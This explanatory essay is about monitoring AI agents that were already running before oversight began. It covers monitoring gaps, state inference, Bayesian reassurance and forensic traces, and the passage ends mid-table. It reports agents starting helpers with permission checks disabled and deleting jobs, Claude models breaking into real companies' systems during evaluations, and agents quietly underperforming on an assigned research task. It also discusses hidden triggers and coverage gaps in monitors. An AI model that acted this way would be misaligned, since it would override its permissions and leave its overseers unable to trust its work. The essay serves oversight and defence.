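# Overseeing an AI Agent That Was Already Running Before the Monitor Arrived

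## How does an agent come to run before anyone is watching it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools, and acts on files, accounts or other systems. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can send an email, read the reply, edit a spreadsheet and carry on for days. Organisations generally want a person or a program to monitor this work, but monitoring often begins after the agent has already read documents, sent messages and made changes, so the overseer has to judge work that nobody watched from the start.

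*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) offers a workable test for what counts as an agent. The software must reach a language model, over the internet or on the same machine. It must run a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and it must have tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, a browser or the file system. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines pass this test.

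Much of an agent is ordinary code. The model takes in text and produces text, and the *harness* is the code around it that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. The text the model gets at each step, its *context window*, contains the instructions and recent messages and results, so it holds most of the agent's short-term state. The window is limited in size, so on long jobs many harnesses replace older text with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Many agents also have *persistent memory*, notes or databases that they write in one session and read in later ones.

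A *run* is everything an agent reads, produces and does, in order, from start to finish. A *monitor* is a person, program or model that watches a run and may be able to block actions or stop the run. A *late monitor* begins watching after the run has started. The *joining point* is the step at which it begins watching, and the *unseen part* is all the steps before that.

### Why the beginning matters

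This example uses an invented agent in the office of a mid-sized company. It can read and send mail, edit the shared files, browse the web and make payments from a company account. An office manager set it up to handle supplier invoices and routine correspondence, and it has now run for nine days. In each step, the model gets its input and produces output, and the harness carries out any tool call. The company connects a monitor at step 4,000, so steps 1 to 3,999 ran unmonitored.

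Suppose that at step 4,003 the agent pays a supplier €1,900. The invoice is in the right folder, the amount is correct, and the account number matches the one in the agent's notes. But the agent may have copied that number from a fraudulent email on the second day, some 3,000 steps before the monitor arrived, in which case the money is going to a thief.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, explains why this is more than bad luck. If an agent resets after every task, a designer can judge each task separately, and the agent is behaving well if its current instructions are clean and its current tool calls are authorised. This no longer holds when the agent keeps stored information between tasks. A saved preference can silently fill in the details of a tool call. An old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent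 retrieves it more readily. Text that an attacker planted during one ordinary session can take effect long after the attacker has gone, and inspecting the current instructions will not reveal it.

Some rules also can't be checked without knowing what the agent did from the beginning. If the company lets the agent pay out at most €10,000 a month, whether the next payment is allowed depends on the earlier ones. This is a *history-dependent rule*. A monitor that arrives at step 4,000 starts its count at zero, however much the agent has already spent.

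### How unwatched starts happen

The most familiar case is an employee starting an agent without telling the IT department. Unapproved software is an old problem, but Canale and Soulis argue that agents make it grow faster, because they act with their user's privileges and leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved either. Some of these are themselves agents, so a company that finds an unregistered agent after days of running may not have found the others it created.

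rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document, describes a similar case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, although the employee involved may not have been hiding anything. The employee, whose AI use Anthropic was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and the company's monitoring did not cover those helpers. The problem was discovered when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters, according to a company passage quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

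Monitoring can also start or resume in the middle of a run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company extending its offline monitoring, the review of transcripts after an agent has acted, to most of the internal agent use it had not yet covered. Any agent already running in those areas would have come under monitoring partway through its run.

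Outages have the same effect and can last for months. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filter against biological-weapons requests did not run on 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 outside contractors. These were chats, not agent runs, but the safeguard could fail the same way for agents. The setting that disabled the filter also disabled the log of what it would have flagged, so nothing alerted reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company published a risk report in February while the filter was still off for this traffic, and has since raised its assessment of that month's risk from very low to low.

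Even a monitor that has been present from the first step may not have recorded what a later rule makes relevant. If the office manager decides on day nine that nothing from the personnel folder may leave the company, it matters whether the agent opened that folder on day three, but the monitor may have no record of it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic largely avoided this problem by pausing work while it built a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment. It paused its internal cybersecurity evaluations briefly and its riskier training environments for several weeks. A company that depends on its office agent to pay suppliers will probably be less willing to pause it.

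An agent can also start running inside the company that developed it, since AI developers use new models before anyone else does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that this internal period lasts weeks or months. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement, and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that people used it more autonomously than any earlier model. Some models may stay internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes heavy internal use of a model that Anthropic does not intend to release.

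Agents used inside a company may still be monitored. Anthropic monitored its internal coding agents, but there was a gap in how it monitored the evaluations it ran on models before release. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In several of those evaluations, Claude models broke into real companies' systems.

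Finally, an agent may keep running after the person who set it up stops paying attention to it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, ran as permanent services, each with a human owner, its own machine, an email account and persistent storage. Ding and colleagues note that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. If the owner changes jobs, nothing in such a design makes the agent stop, and whoever inherits it has to monitor an agent that was already running. Documented cases are hard to find, perhaps because they are rare or because nobody notices such an agent until it breaks something.

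### How common this is

Nobody appears to have directly counted how often agents start running before anyone is watching them. Many related figures exist, mostly from companies that sell security or data products, but they measure quite different things.

Reco, an AI security vendor, analysed anonymised telemetry from large enterprises and found that 80% of AI tools run without IT oversight (Muncaster, 2026, *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*). Telemetry is more reliable than asking people, but Reco counted tools, and many AI tools are not agents. Canale and Soulis cite another vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer machines. Half had at least one server installed for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and 43% had two or more AI coding environments. These figures are more relevant because such machines are at least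 equipped to run agents, though developers are not typical office staff.

The rest are surveys of opinion or self-report. *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports a finding by Veeam, which sells data protection software, that 70% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa admit that automated AI workflows touch sensitive data without full oversight. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a poll of 3,600 decision-makers by the firm Vanson Bourne, in which over half said their AI can act on its own and 87% saw a gap in approval and control. In healthcare, TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) covers AI of every kind, not only agents. *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026) shows the scale of the worry by citing the cloud software company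 Nutanix, which found that 87% of executives think unapproved AI "creates business risk", but that figure is weak evidence of how many agents there are.

The independent evidence suggests otherwise. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports on 27 organisations connected with critical infrastructure. Participants described informal use of public chatbots as widespread and routine but reported no evidence of unapproved agents, and several rejected the idea outright, with one explaining that "it's just chat".

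This should lower confidence in the more alarming vendor figures only slightly. Participants could report only the agents they knew about, so they would tend to miss unregistered ones. Critical infrastructure may also be more cautious than other sectors. Detection software misses agents too. The detector that Canale and Soulis built caught an intermittently active test agent in only about one scan in three. Unsupervised AI use seems to be very common, but the share that consists of agents is unknown and probably varies a great deal between a software company and a water utility.

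The most exact coverage figures come from one developer, Anthropic. According to rud.is, one of its offline monitors reads the reasoning and output of models in common agent harnesses without sampling. A second monitor, which also reads the model's input, covers 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and at most 0.02% of the remainder. Even at a company that takes monitoring seriously, whether anyone watched the start of a run depends heavily on how the agent was started.

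### What the late monitor has to work with

How much harm a late start does depends on what somebody, or something, wrote down in the meantime. There are four starting positions.

The best is a complete record that nobody has read. For the office agent this would mean a log of all 3,999 earlier steps, with every input, output, tool call and result. The monitor can then catch up by reading, though there can be a lot to read. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for evaluations in which Claude had reached the open internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August, some seven months later. The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search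 found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

More often the record is partial. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey in which only 49% of organisations could audit every action of their agents, while 70% let agents act without human sign-off. The office company might have the sent mail and the bank statement but no list of the web pages the agent read, and no copy of the text the model was given when it decided to pay. Investigators can still learn a lot from a partial record. After the contractor outage, Anthropic had lost the filter's flags but still had retained conversations, so it checked them with a newer model. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 conversations, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

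In the third position, the only record is one that the agent wrote itself. For the office agent, this means its notes and the cheerful summary it mails the manager every evening. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes an episode that came close to this. Several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for training data that looks harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent had misgivings, decided to polish existing methods instead of finding new ones, and wrote this down. Later agents did the same. The researchers could also check other outputs, mainly automated scores, but those stayed normal. After three days, somebody wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. The notes happened to be candid, but nothing guaranteed this.

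In the last position, there is no record at all, as with the deleted jobs at Anthropic. The company believes that the helper agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is quite plausible, but Anthropic cannot confirm it without a log of what the agent did.

An organisation can be in several of these positions at once. At step 4,000, the office company may have its bank's complete record of payments, a partial record of file changes, and only the agent's own account of why it acted. The company therefore has to check its records of mail, files, web and payments separately before it can say how much of the nine days' history is lost.

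## What does the agent's present behaviour reveal about its past?

If the office company has no record of a step, it can still watch the agent and test it. The manager could tell the agent to make a small payment, see which account receives the money, and infer what the agent must have read earlier. Computer scientists have studied this kind of inference since the 1950s on machines far simpler than a language model, and they know quite precisely when it works on those machines.

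The simple machine is a *finite-state machine*, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state, and both depend only on the present state and the input. In 1956 Edward Moore published a paper of thought experiments on such machines. The experimenter has a machine's complete diagram but does not know its current state, and can find out only by feeding in inputs and watching the outputs. *Synchronizing Automata and the Černý Conjecture* (Volkov, 2008) describes the practical question as how to regain control of a device, such as a computer or a relay system, whose state nobody knew. A monitor that arrives after an agent has started running has much the same problem.

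### Keeping a list of possible states

The observer starts with a list of every state the machine could be in. After each input, the observer crosses out the states that would have produced a different output and replaces each remaining state with the one it leads to.

Sandberg (2005), in *Homing and Synchronizing Sequences*, works through a machine with three states. After the first input, an output of 1 leaves one possible state and an output of 0 leaves two. In the second case, both states give the same output on the next input, so there are still two possible states, though not the same two as before. A further input separates them. The number of possible states never grows, because each state has exactly one successor for a given input. It shrinks when an output rules a state out, which tells the observer something about the past, or when two states lead to the same next state, which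 does not.

A hypothetical version of the office agent illustrates the difference. The agent keeps a supplier's account number in both its context window and its notes. A fraudulent email may have given it a false number before the monitor joined, so the agent is in one of three states. In "Clean", both places hold the right number. In "Window", the context window holds the false number, but the notes still hold the right one. In "Both", both hold the false one.

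The monitor can see two kinds of event, payments and reloads. In a payment, the agent uses the number in its window, and the harness then copies that number into the notes. In a reload, the harness empties the window and refills it from the notes. No more fraudulent mail arrives, and nothing else changes the notes.

| State before | Account used in a payment | State after the payment | Number loaded in a reload | State after the reload |
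|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | right | Clean | right | Clean |
| Window | false | Both | right | Clean |
| Both | false | Both | false | Both |

Suppose the monitor first sees a reload that brings in the right number. It can then rule out Both. The other two states both lead to Clean after this reload, so the monitor can be certain that the agent now holds the right number, but it cannot tell whether a fraudulent email ever reached the agent. No later test can settle this, because the agent behaves identically from then on in either case.

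If the first event is a payment to the false account, the monitor can rule out Clean, and the agent must now be in Both. The monitor again can't tell whether the agent was already in Both before the payment. This matters to the company because the false number gets into the notes only through a payment, so if the notes were already false, the thief has been paid at least twice.

### Three things an observer might want to find

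Finding the starting state is the hardest task. In the office example, every pair of states has a test that separates it. A payment separates Clean from Window, and a reload separates Window from Both. A machine with this property is called *minimal*. Even so, no test is certain to reveal where the agent started, because either a payment or a reload has to come first, and a payment merges Window with Both while a reload merges Clean with Window.

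*Principles and Methods of Testing Finite-State Machines* (Lee and Yannakakis, 1996) surveys the field that grew out of Moore's paper. Lee and Yannakakis's later overview, *Conformance Testing*, explains that some minimal machines have no test that identifies the starting state. Others have one, but if the tester must fix the whole sequence of inputs in advance, its length can grow exponentially with the number of states, and even deciding whether such a sequence exists is intractable. If the tester can choose each input based on the earlier outputs, an efficient procedure can decide whether a test exists, and *Testing, Optimization, and Games* (Yannakakis) puts the test's length at no more than the order of the square of the number of states.

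An observer who has the diagram of a minimal machine can always find its current state. The observer picks two states that are still possible, applies a test that separates them, which rules out at least one, and repeats this until one state remains. With n states, each test takes at most n − 1 inputs and the observer needs at most n − 1 tests, so the limit is (n − 1)² inputs. Sandberg reports that Hibbard lowered this limit to n(n − 1)/2 in 1961, and that some machines need that many inputs even if the observer adapts the test to the outputs. For a machine with 100 states, the lower limit is 4,950 inputs. For the office machine, which has three states, it is three, though a single payment or reload is enough.

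The observer often learns the current state without learning the starting one. Sandberg describes a four-state machine and a test of two inputs. The machine outputs 10 from one starting state, 00 from another, and 01 from the other two. After 01, the observer can't tell which of those two the machine started in, but knows its current state because both lead to the same one.

An overseer may also want to drive the machine into a known state, whatever its past, without looking at its outputs. Volkov gives the example of a satellite that cannot send data back because it is behind the Moon. Factories do something similar with parts on a conveyor belt. In one of Volkov's examples, a row of nine high and low obstacles turns a part to the same final orientation, whichever of four it arrived in, without a sensor.

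Not every machine allows this. *Quadratic reset bounds for finite maximal prefix codes* (Chadha, 2026) shows why, using the example of a reader who joins a coded message partway through and does not know where the codewords begin. If the codewords are a, ba and bb, every a ends a codeword, so the reader knows where the next one begins as soon as an a arrives. If the codewords are aa, ab, ba and bb, the reader can never tell whether they begin on the odd or the even letters, however long the message is.

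The condition is that every pair of states can be merged by some sequence of inputs. Szykuła (2026), in *Synchronizing Automata*, notes that a computer can check this in time proportional to the square of the number of states. Under the Černý conjecture, if any sequence merges all n states, then one with at most (n − 1)² inputs does. Fernau (2026), in *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata*, still treats the conjecture as open. The best proven limit is about 0.1654n³, which for 100 states is roughly 165,000 inputs, compared with the conjectured 9,801. Most machines seem to need far fewer inputs than the worst case. Szykuła cites a proof that a random machine with two inputs almost always needs a sequence with length only on the order of √n log n.

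In the office example, no series of payments and reloads brings Clean and Both to the same state, so the company cannot get the agent into a known state by ordinary use. It can add an operation that copies the right number from the accounting system into both places, which takes all three states to Clean in one step. After that, the agent's state no longer shows which of the three histories occurred, so an overseer who wants to know whether there was a fraud should look or test before restoring anything. A test can expose a false number in the window only by sending the thief a payment, but one cent is enough.

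### Verdicts when part of the run is missing

An overseer often needs to know only whether the agent broke a rule, not the agent's exact state. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running systems against formal rules, commonly uses three verdicts. In *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021), the verdict is "violated" if the rule fails no matter how the run continues, "satisfied" if it holds no matter how the run continues, and "unknown" otherwise.

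This definition assumes that the monitor has seen everything so far. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, handles gaps by considering every execution that fits the observations. A late monitor's verdict must therefore hold for every possible version of what it missed and for every possible future.

Suppose the agent must never mail a personnel file outside the company. If the monitor sees the agent do so, the verdict is "violated" whatever happened earlier. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", and it stays "unknown" even after the agent has shut down for good, when a monitor present from the first step could report "satisfied". Now suppose the agent must at some point send the manager a list of suppliers. If the monitor sees the agent send the list, the verdict is "satisfied". If it doesn't, it can never report "violated", because the agent may have sent the list before the monitor arrived.

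A monitor that starts late cannot check some rules. If the agent's very first message had to go to the manager, nothing the monitor sees after joining can show whether it did. Ferrando and Cardoso call a stretch of events an *ugly prefix* if no further observation can settle the verdict. They recommend that a monitor recognise this and give up on the rule, which frees its computing power for something else. They were writing about rules for an endless future, such as that something must keep happening forever, but an unseen beginning can have the same effect.

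Careless programming can turn "unknown" into a definite answer. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors treat a fact missing from the record as false. They fix this by splitting each fact into two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", so that a gap in the record counts as neither. The late monitor makes the same mistake when it starts its payment count at zero, because that assumes the agent made no payments before the monitor arrived.

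*Diagnosis* is about a single hidden event, such as a fault. A system is diagnosable if, whenever the fault happens, the observer can eventually be certain that it did. In Bollig's small examples, a system normally emits the same signal at every step. If the signal changes permanently just after a fault, the system is diagnosable. It is still diagnosable if the change can take any length of time to appear, but then the observer can never conclude from an unchanged signal that no fault has happened. If the signal never changes, the observer cannot detect the fault.

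In one of Bollig's systems, a fault causes a single blank, after which the normal signal resumes. Bollig counts the system as diagnosable because an observer who has been watching sees the blank. An observer who arrives one step later sees only the normal signal and will never learn that the fault occurred. Starting late therefore does the most harm when a fault leaves only a brief sign, and may do none when the sign is permanent.

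An attacker would like the system to be *opaque*, which means that the observer can never be certain the secret event took place. Opacity is a stronger property than undiagnosability, because an opaque system hides the event in every run, while a system is undiagnosable if even one faulty run escapes notice. The invented office agent is undiagnosable but not opaque, since a reload can hide a fraudulent email permanently, but a payment to the false account exposes it.

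### Working backwards from the final state

Investigators of computer crime usually work backwards from a machine's final state to the events that produced it. Pavel Gladyshev and Ahmed Patel turned this into a procedure in *Finite State Machine Approach to Digital Event Reconstruction* (2004). The investigator lists every state and event that could have led to the final state in one step, then repeats this for each earlier state. Discarding the sequences that contradict other evidence leaves every history that fits.

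Their example is a dispute over a printer that Alice and Bob share. Alice says that she has never used it and should not have to pay for it. The printer's job list holds two finished jobs, both Bob's. But the printer puts each new job in the first free place on the list, and a place counts as free once its job has finished. Bob's job could have landed in the second place only if an unfinished job occupied the first. The printer accepts only one unfinished job per user, so that job must have been Alice's, and a later job of Bob's must have overwritten it. The final state of the list therefore proves that Alice used the printer, even though none of her jobs remain on it.

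The same method works on the office agent but reveals less. If the agent is now in Clean, the last event was a payment from Clean, a reload from Clean or a reload from Window, so a fraudulent email may or may not have come and gone. If the agent is in Both, some payment must have gone to the false account, and the company can look for it in the bank statement. If the statement shows no such payment, the diagram is wrong and the false number got into the notes some other way. The list of possible states can only shrink as the observer works forwards, but it can grow with every step as the investigator works backwards, because several states may lead to the same one. Outside evidence such as a bank statement often keeps the list manageable.

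### How reassuring is good behaviour?

So far the observer has reasoned only about what is certain. In practice, an overseer may feel reassured after watching an agent behave well for some days, and can use probability theory to work out how reassured to be. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

Suppose that, when the monitor joins, there is a 2% chance that somebody has compromised the agent. A compromised agent shows a visible sign in 1% of its steps, independently from one step to the next, and a sound agent never shows one. The monitor watches 200 steps and sees no sign. A compromised agent would get through 200 steps without a sign with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that the agent is compromised:

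0.02 × 0.134 / (0.02 × 0.134 + 0.98) ≈ 0.0027

The probability has fallen from 2% to about 0.27%. Another 100 clean steps would bring it down to 0.1%.

This depends heavily on the 1%, which nobody would know in a real case. If a compromised agent shows a sign in only one step in a thousand, 200 clean steps leave the probability at about 1.6%. Clean steps also count only if a sign could have appeared in them. If the false account number shows up only in payments, and the agent spent 195 of the 200 steps sorting newsletters, the monitor has made only five useful observations.

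If the harm was a single past act, clean steps are no evidence against it. An agent that mailed out the personnel folder on the third day and has done honest work since is as likely to produce 200 clean steps as an agent that never touched the folder. The figure therefore stays at 2%, and would stay there after 200,000 steps. The same is true of an agent that is waiting for a trigger, such as a particular phrase in an email, as long as the trigger does not arrive.

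An overseer usually will not know which kind of compromise to expect. Suppose the 2% chance of compromise is split evenly between an agent that shows signs at the rate above and one that shows none. After 200 clean steps, the total falls to about 1.1%, but further watching cannot bring it below 1%, because clean steps are evidence only against the kind of compromise that shows signs.

Active testing does not help much against triggers either. Yannakakis describes a machine built like a combination lock, which shows its special behaviour only after one sequence of inputs. With d possible inputs and n states, a tester may have to try dⁿ⁻¹ combinations, a result that goes back to Moore. A trigger of three words in a set order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, would have a trillion possible combinations. A tester with some idea of what an attacker would choose could do much better, but would have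 no guarantee of finding the trigger.

### Where language-model agents differ

The exact results above require a diagram of every state and of what each input does to it, which nobody has for a language-model agent. In Bollig's terms, a white-box system has a model that accurately reflects the implementation, a gray-box system has a model that leaves things out on purpose, and a black-box system has no reliable model. An office agent is a mixture, since an engineer can read the harness code but cannot predict from the language model's internals how the model will respond to each possible email.

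The agent would also have too many states for the method to work. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A context window of 100,000 tokens, with 100,000 possibilities for each, can hold 10 to the power 500,000 different texts. Each text is a different state, and the files and the bank account add more. When n is that large, a limit of n(n − 1)/2 inputs is too high to be useful.

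Lee and Yannakakis list what a tester has to assume about a black box before any test can show that it works as designed. One assumption is that its number of states has a limit, because otherwise someone could always build a faulty machine that passes the given test. Another is that the machine does not change during the experiment, but a developer may replace an agent's model, or an employee may edit its harness, halfway through. The tester also normally chooses all the inputs, but an office agent keeps receiving other people's mail.

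A real agent's behaviour is also partly random. In the invented example, a payment to the right account proves that the window did not hold the false number. But a real agent with the false number in its window might still pay correctly, perhaps because it happened to look the number up again. The overseer therefore can't rule out states on such evidence and has to give each one a probability, as in the calculation above.

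Repetition can make up for some of this. Yannakakis notes that testing a machine with random behaviour is easy if the tester can reliably reset it, because they can repeat a test from the same state until even an unlikely output has almost certainly appeared. Similarly, if a harness can save and reload an agent's text, the overseer can put one question to many identical copies. If a compromised agent gives an odd answer one time in twenty, 60 copies have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. This works only for tests whose effects stay inside the copies, because nobody can reset sent mail or completed payments.

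Merged histories remain a problem even without a diagram, and however random the agent's behaviour is. If two histories have left the same text in the window, the same files and the same balances in every account, the model receives the same input and each possible output has the same probability after either one, so the overseer learns no more about which history occurred from sixty copies than from one. Real histories probably seldom merge this completely, because an agent that works for nine days leaves many small differences behind. But a difference in a file may never affect what the agent does, and then only someone who opens the file will find it.

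Unlike Moore's experimenter, who could not look inside the machine, an overseer with access to the text the harness stores can read much of an agent's state. Lee and Yannakakis discuss machines with a *status message*, a special input that makes the machine output its current state. Testing becomes very easy if the message is reliable. Asking the agent what it has done is a kind of status message, but not a reliable one. For finite-state machines, Lee and Yannakakis get round an unreliable status message by sending it twice in each state, but an agent with a false entry in its notes would probably give the same wrong answer both times.

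## What traces does a running agent leave, and how long do they last?

An overseer who cannot rely on the agent's answers can look at what it left on the machine. Stored files can reveal a fraudulent email even after a reload has erased the email's effects on the agent's behaviour.

### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. It can run commands, control a browser, send email and start helper agents. *Agents of Chaos* reports experiments on it. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) believe their study, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

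Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and read its source code to see where it might store data. They then copied the whole disk before and after each action they performed, such as setting up the agent, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and having it start helpers. A program listed every file that was new, missing, renamed or different in the second copy, leaving out the operating system's background activity. Gruber and Hilgert opened those files and checked the contents against the actions they had performed. An investigator can use the resulting catalogue to decide where to look on a machine whose history nobody knows.

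Almost all the traces were in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The most informative files were the session transcripts, which record a conversation event by event. They contain the user's messages, the model's replies, whatever reasoning the model's provider supplies, and every tool call. Each call shares an identifier with its result, so an investigator can match a command to its outcome. Telegram messages also include the sender's name and account number, and the time.

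Old copies of the configuration file also show roughly which model and permissions the agent had on a given date. The agent's notes contain what it has stored about its user and its work. One file lists scheduled jobs, which the agent carries out without a new request, and another lists the helpers it has started. A separate runtime log records the program's internal events.

An investigator can learn more from the files together than from any one of them alone. When the agent reads or edits its notes through its tools, the transcript keeps the text, so an investigator can recover earlier versions of the notes. If the office agent ran on OpenClaw and copied a false account number into its notes on the second day, the transcript should contain both the edit and the email the agent read beforehand. The transcript would not show an edit that a person made directly in the file. An investigator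 can also check the transcript against the runtime log. A tool call that appears only in the log suggests that somebody has tampered with the transcript.

In a helper agent's transcript, instructions from the main agent look like messages from a user, so an investigator who read only that file might blame a person for something the main agent ordered. The main agent's transcript records the call that started the helper, which shows where the instructions came from. Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each important action back in this way and then classifying it as directly instructed, as the agent's reading of an ambiguous instruction, as the agent's own initiative, or as impossible to determine.

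### Other systems leave less

Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five classes of evidence and compare OpenClaw with two systems that others examined in 2024. Clinton Walker and colleagues studied AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents. Evangelos Dragonas and colleagues studied the ChatGPT mobile app, which is a chatbot, not an agent.

| Class of evidence | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT app |
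|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text or summaries in the transcripts | None, apart from scraps of model replies in working memory | None, only the model version |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, persona files, credentials | Agent definitions and settings in program scripts | App settings, account details, custom instructions |
| Knowledge | Notes, daily memory files, search index | The current conversation, in working memory only | Chat history |
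| Communication | Messages and attachments from each channel | Encrypted traffic to OpenAI | Chats, voice recordings, uploaded files |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs, helper records | None | Almost none |

The gaps in the ChatGPT column are expected, since the app runs no tools on the phone. AutoGen's gaps are more worrying because agents built with it do take actions. Its developers had deprecated its runtime logging, and Walker and colleagues did not include reasoning or structured records of actions among the kinds of evidence they looked for, so some of the gaps may reflect how they searched rather than what the software leaves. Even so, an overseer cannot assume that an agent that does as much as OpenClaw leaves as many traces.

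Everything the two earlier studies found fits into the five classes. This is only mild support for the scheme, because the classes are broad and Gruber and Hilgert worked from published lists without examining the other two systems themselves. The scheme is still useful as a checklist, because an investigator who finds nothing under one heading at least knows that something is missing.

### How long the traces last

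The runtime log is the shortest-lived of OpenClaw's main records. OpenClaw writes about one log file a day and deletes files more than 24 hours old. In the early 2026 version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, it deletes them only when logging starts or someone changes the logging settings. An agent that has run for nine days without a restart may therefore still have nine days of logs, and restarting it would delete most of them.

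Entries in the list of helpers can disappear even faster. Depending on the settings, OpenClaw removes a helper's entry either as soon as the helper finishes or later, by default 60 minutes after creating it. An overseer who arrives two hours after a helper did damage may find no entry for it, although the helper's transcript often remains on disk.

Deleted conversations, however, tend to survive. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index and adds the word "deleted" and the time to the transcript's file name, but leaves the contents in place.

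These details change quickly. By October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, the program kept transcripts in a database instead of text files. Deleting a session still leaves a compressed archive, which has no age limit by default, but the program starts removing the oldest archives once an agent exceeds its disk budget of 10 gigabytes. After 30 days, OpenClaw archives inactive conversations with people but can delete the sessions of helpers and scheduled jobs. Retention is shortest for the work that people are least likely to have watched. When a scheduled job runs in its own session, OpenClaw deletes that session after 24 hours by default, though a compressed copy may survive, and keeps the history of the job's runs for seven days.

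Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps plain-text transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and the user can change that period. A monitor that joins a run on its fortieth day may find the first ten days of transcripts gone.

### What the traces leave out

Even a complete set of OpenClaw's files does not contain the exact text that the model received at each step, because the harness does not save it. A report in the session index sometimes lists which files went into the context window, but it may be missing or describe only the latest step. Markers in the transcript show where compaction took place. From these records and the other files, an investigator can work out roughly what was in the context window when the model decided to pay an invoice, but cannot be sure that a particular sentence was there.

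The record of the model's reasoning also has gaps. OpenClaw stores only what the model's provider sends, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries along with the original reasoning in encrypted form. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but a summary can omit the deciding factor in a model's choice, and even the full reasoning may not include it.

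Identical requests can leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of tasks that it checks periodically. Even when they held fixed everything they controlled, they could not make the agent behave identically from one run to the next. They attribute this to partly random model output, slight differences in the assembled context, and outside services that do not always return the same response. The configuration files and folder layout, which ordinary code produces, did stay the same. An investigator who finds no scheduled job can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder, and has to search every place where the agent might have put one.

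Gruber and Hilgert examined only the disk, on one operating system, so a live investigation that also covered working memory and network traffic might recover more than they did. They did not test how well the traces survive over longer periods.

### Collecting the most perishable evidence first

Computer investigators have long followed the rule of collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a best-practice document better known as RFC 3227, gives an example order for a typical computer: the processor's registers and cache, working memory and the tables of processes and network routes, temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, the physical layout of the network, and archive media. It also advises investigators to collect evidence before analysing it. This matters for an agent because the list of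 its helpers may disappear while a manager is reading transcripts.

NIST, the US standards institute, gives a more specific order in its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) for data that vanish when a computer loses power:

1. network connections
2. login sessions
3. the contents of memory
4. running processes
5. open files
6. the network configuration
7. the system's clock

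Connections and logins come first because a connection can time out or a user can log off at any moment. NIST also warns that almost any action on a running computer alters some of these data, so an organisation should decide in advance when they are worth collecting.

Both documents warn against switching the machine off too early. An orderly shutdown closes files, deletes temporary ones and may clear the part of the disk that holds overflow from memory. Cutting the power preserves more of this data but can corrupt open files. Disconnecting the machine from the network is also risky, because an attacker may have installed software that wipes the evidence when the connection drops. With OpenClaw, a restart also triggers a clean-up of the runtime logs. Pausing the agent while someone copies its files would stop it from overwriting them, although pausing has drawbacks too.

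Brezinski and Killalea also tell investigators not to trust the programs on the suspect machine and to bring their own tools on protected media. Asking the agent to collect its own logs would break this rule. The agent might choose the wrong files, and the request would add text to the context window the overseer wants to preserve, perhaps enough to trigger compaction.

The table below applies the rule to an agent, listing the shortest-lived traces first. The lifetimes for local files are the defaults in OpenClaw and Claude Code, and other harnesses may have very different ones.

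| Trace | What it shows | How long it lasts | Who could have altered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network connections and working memory | Which machines the agent is connected to, which programs it is running, what text the harness is holding | Changes constantly and vanishes when the program or machine stops | The agent, or malicious software on the machine |
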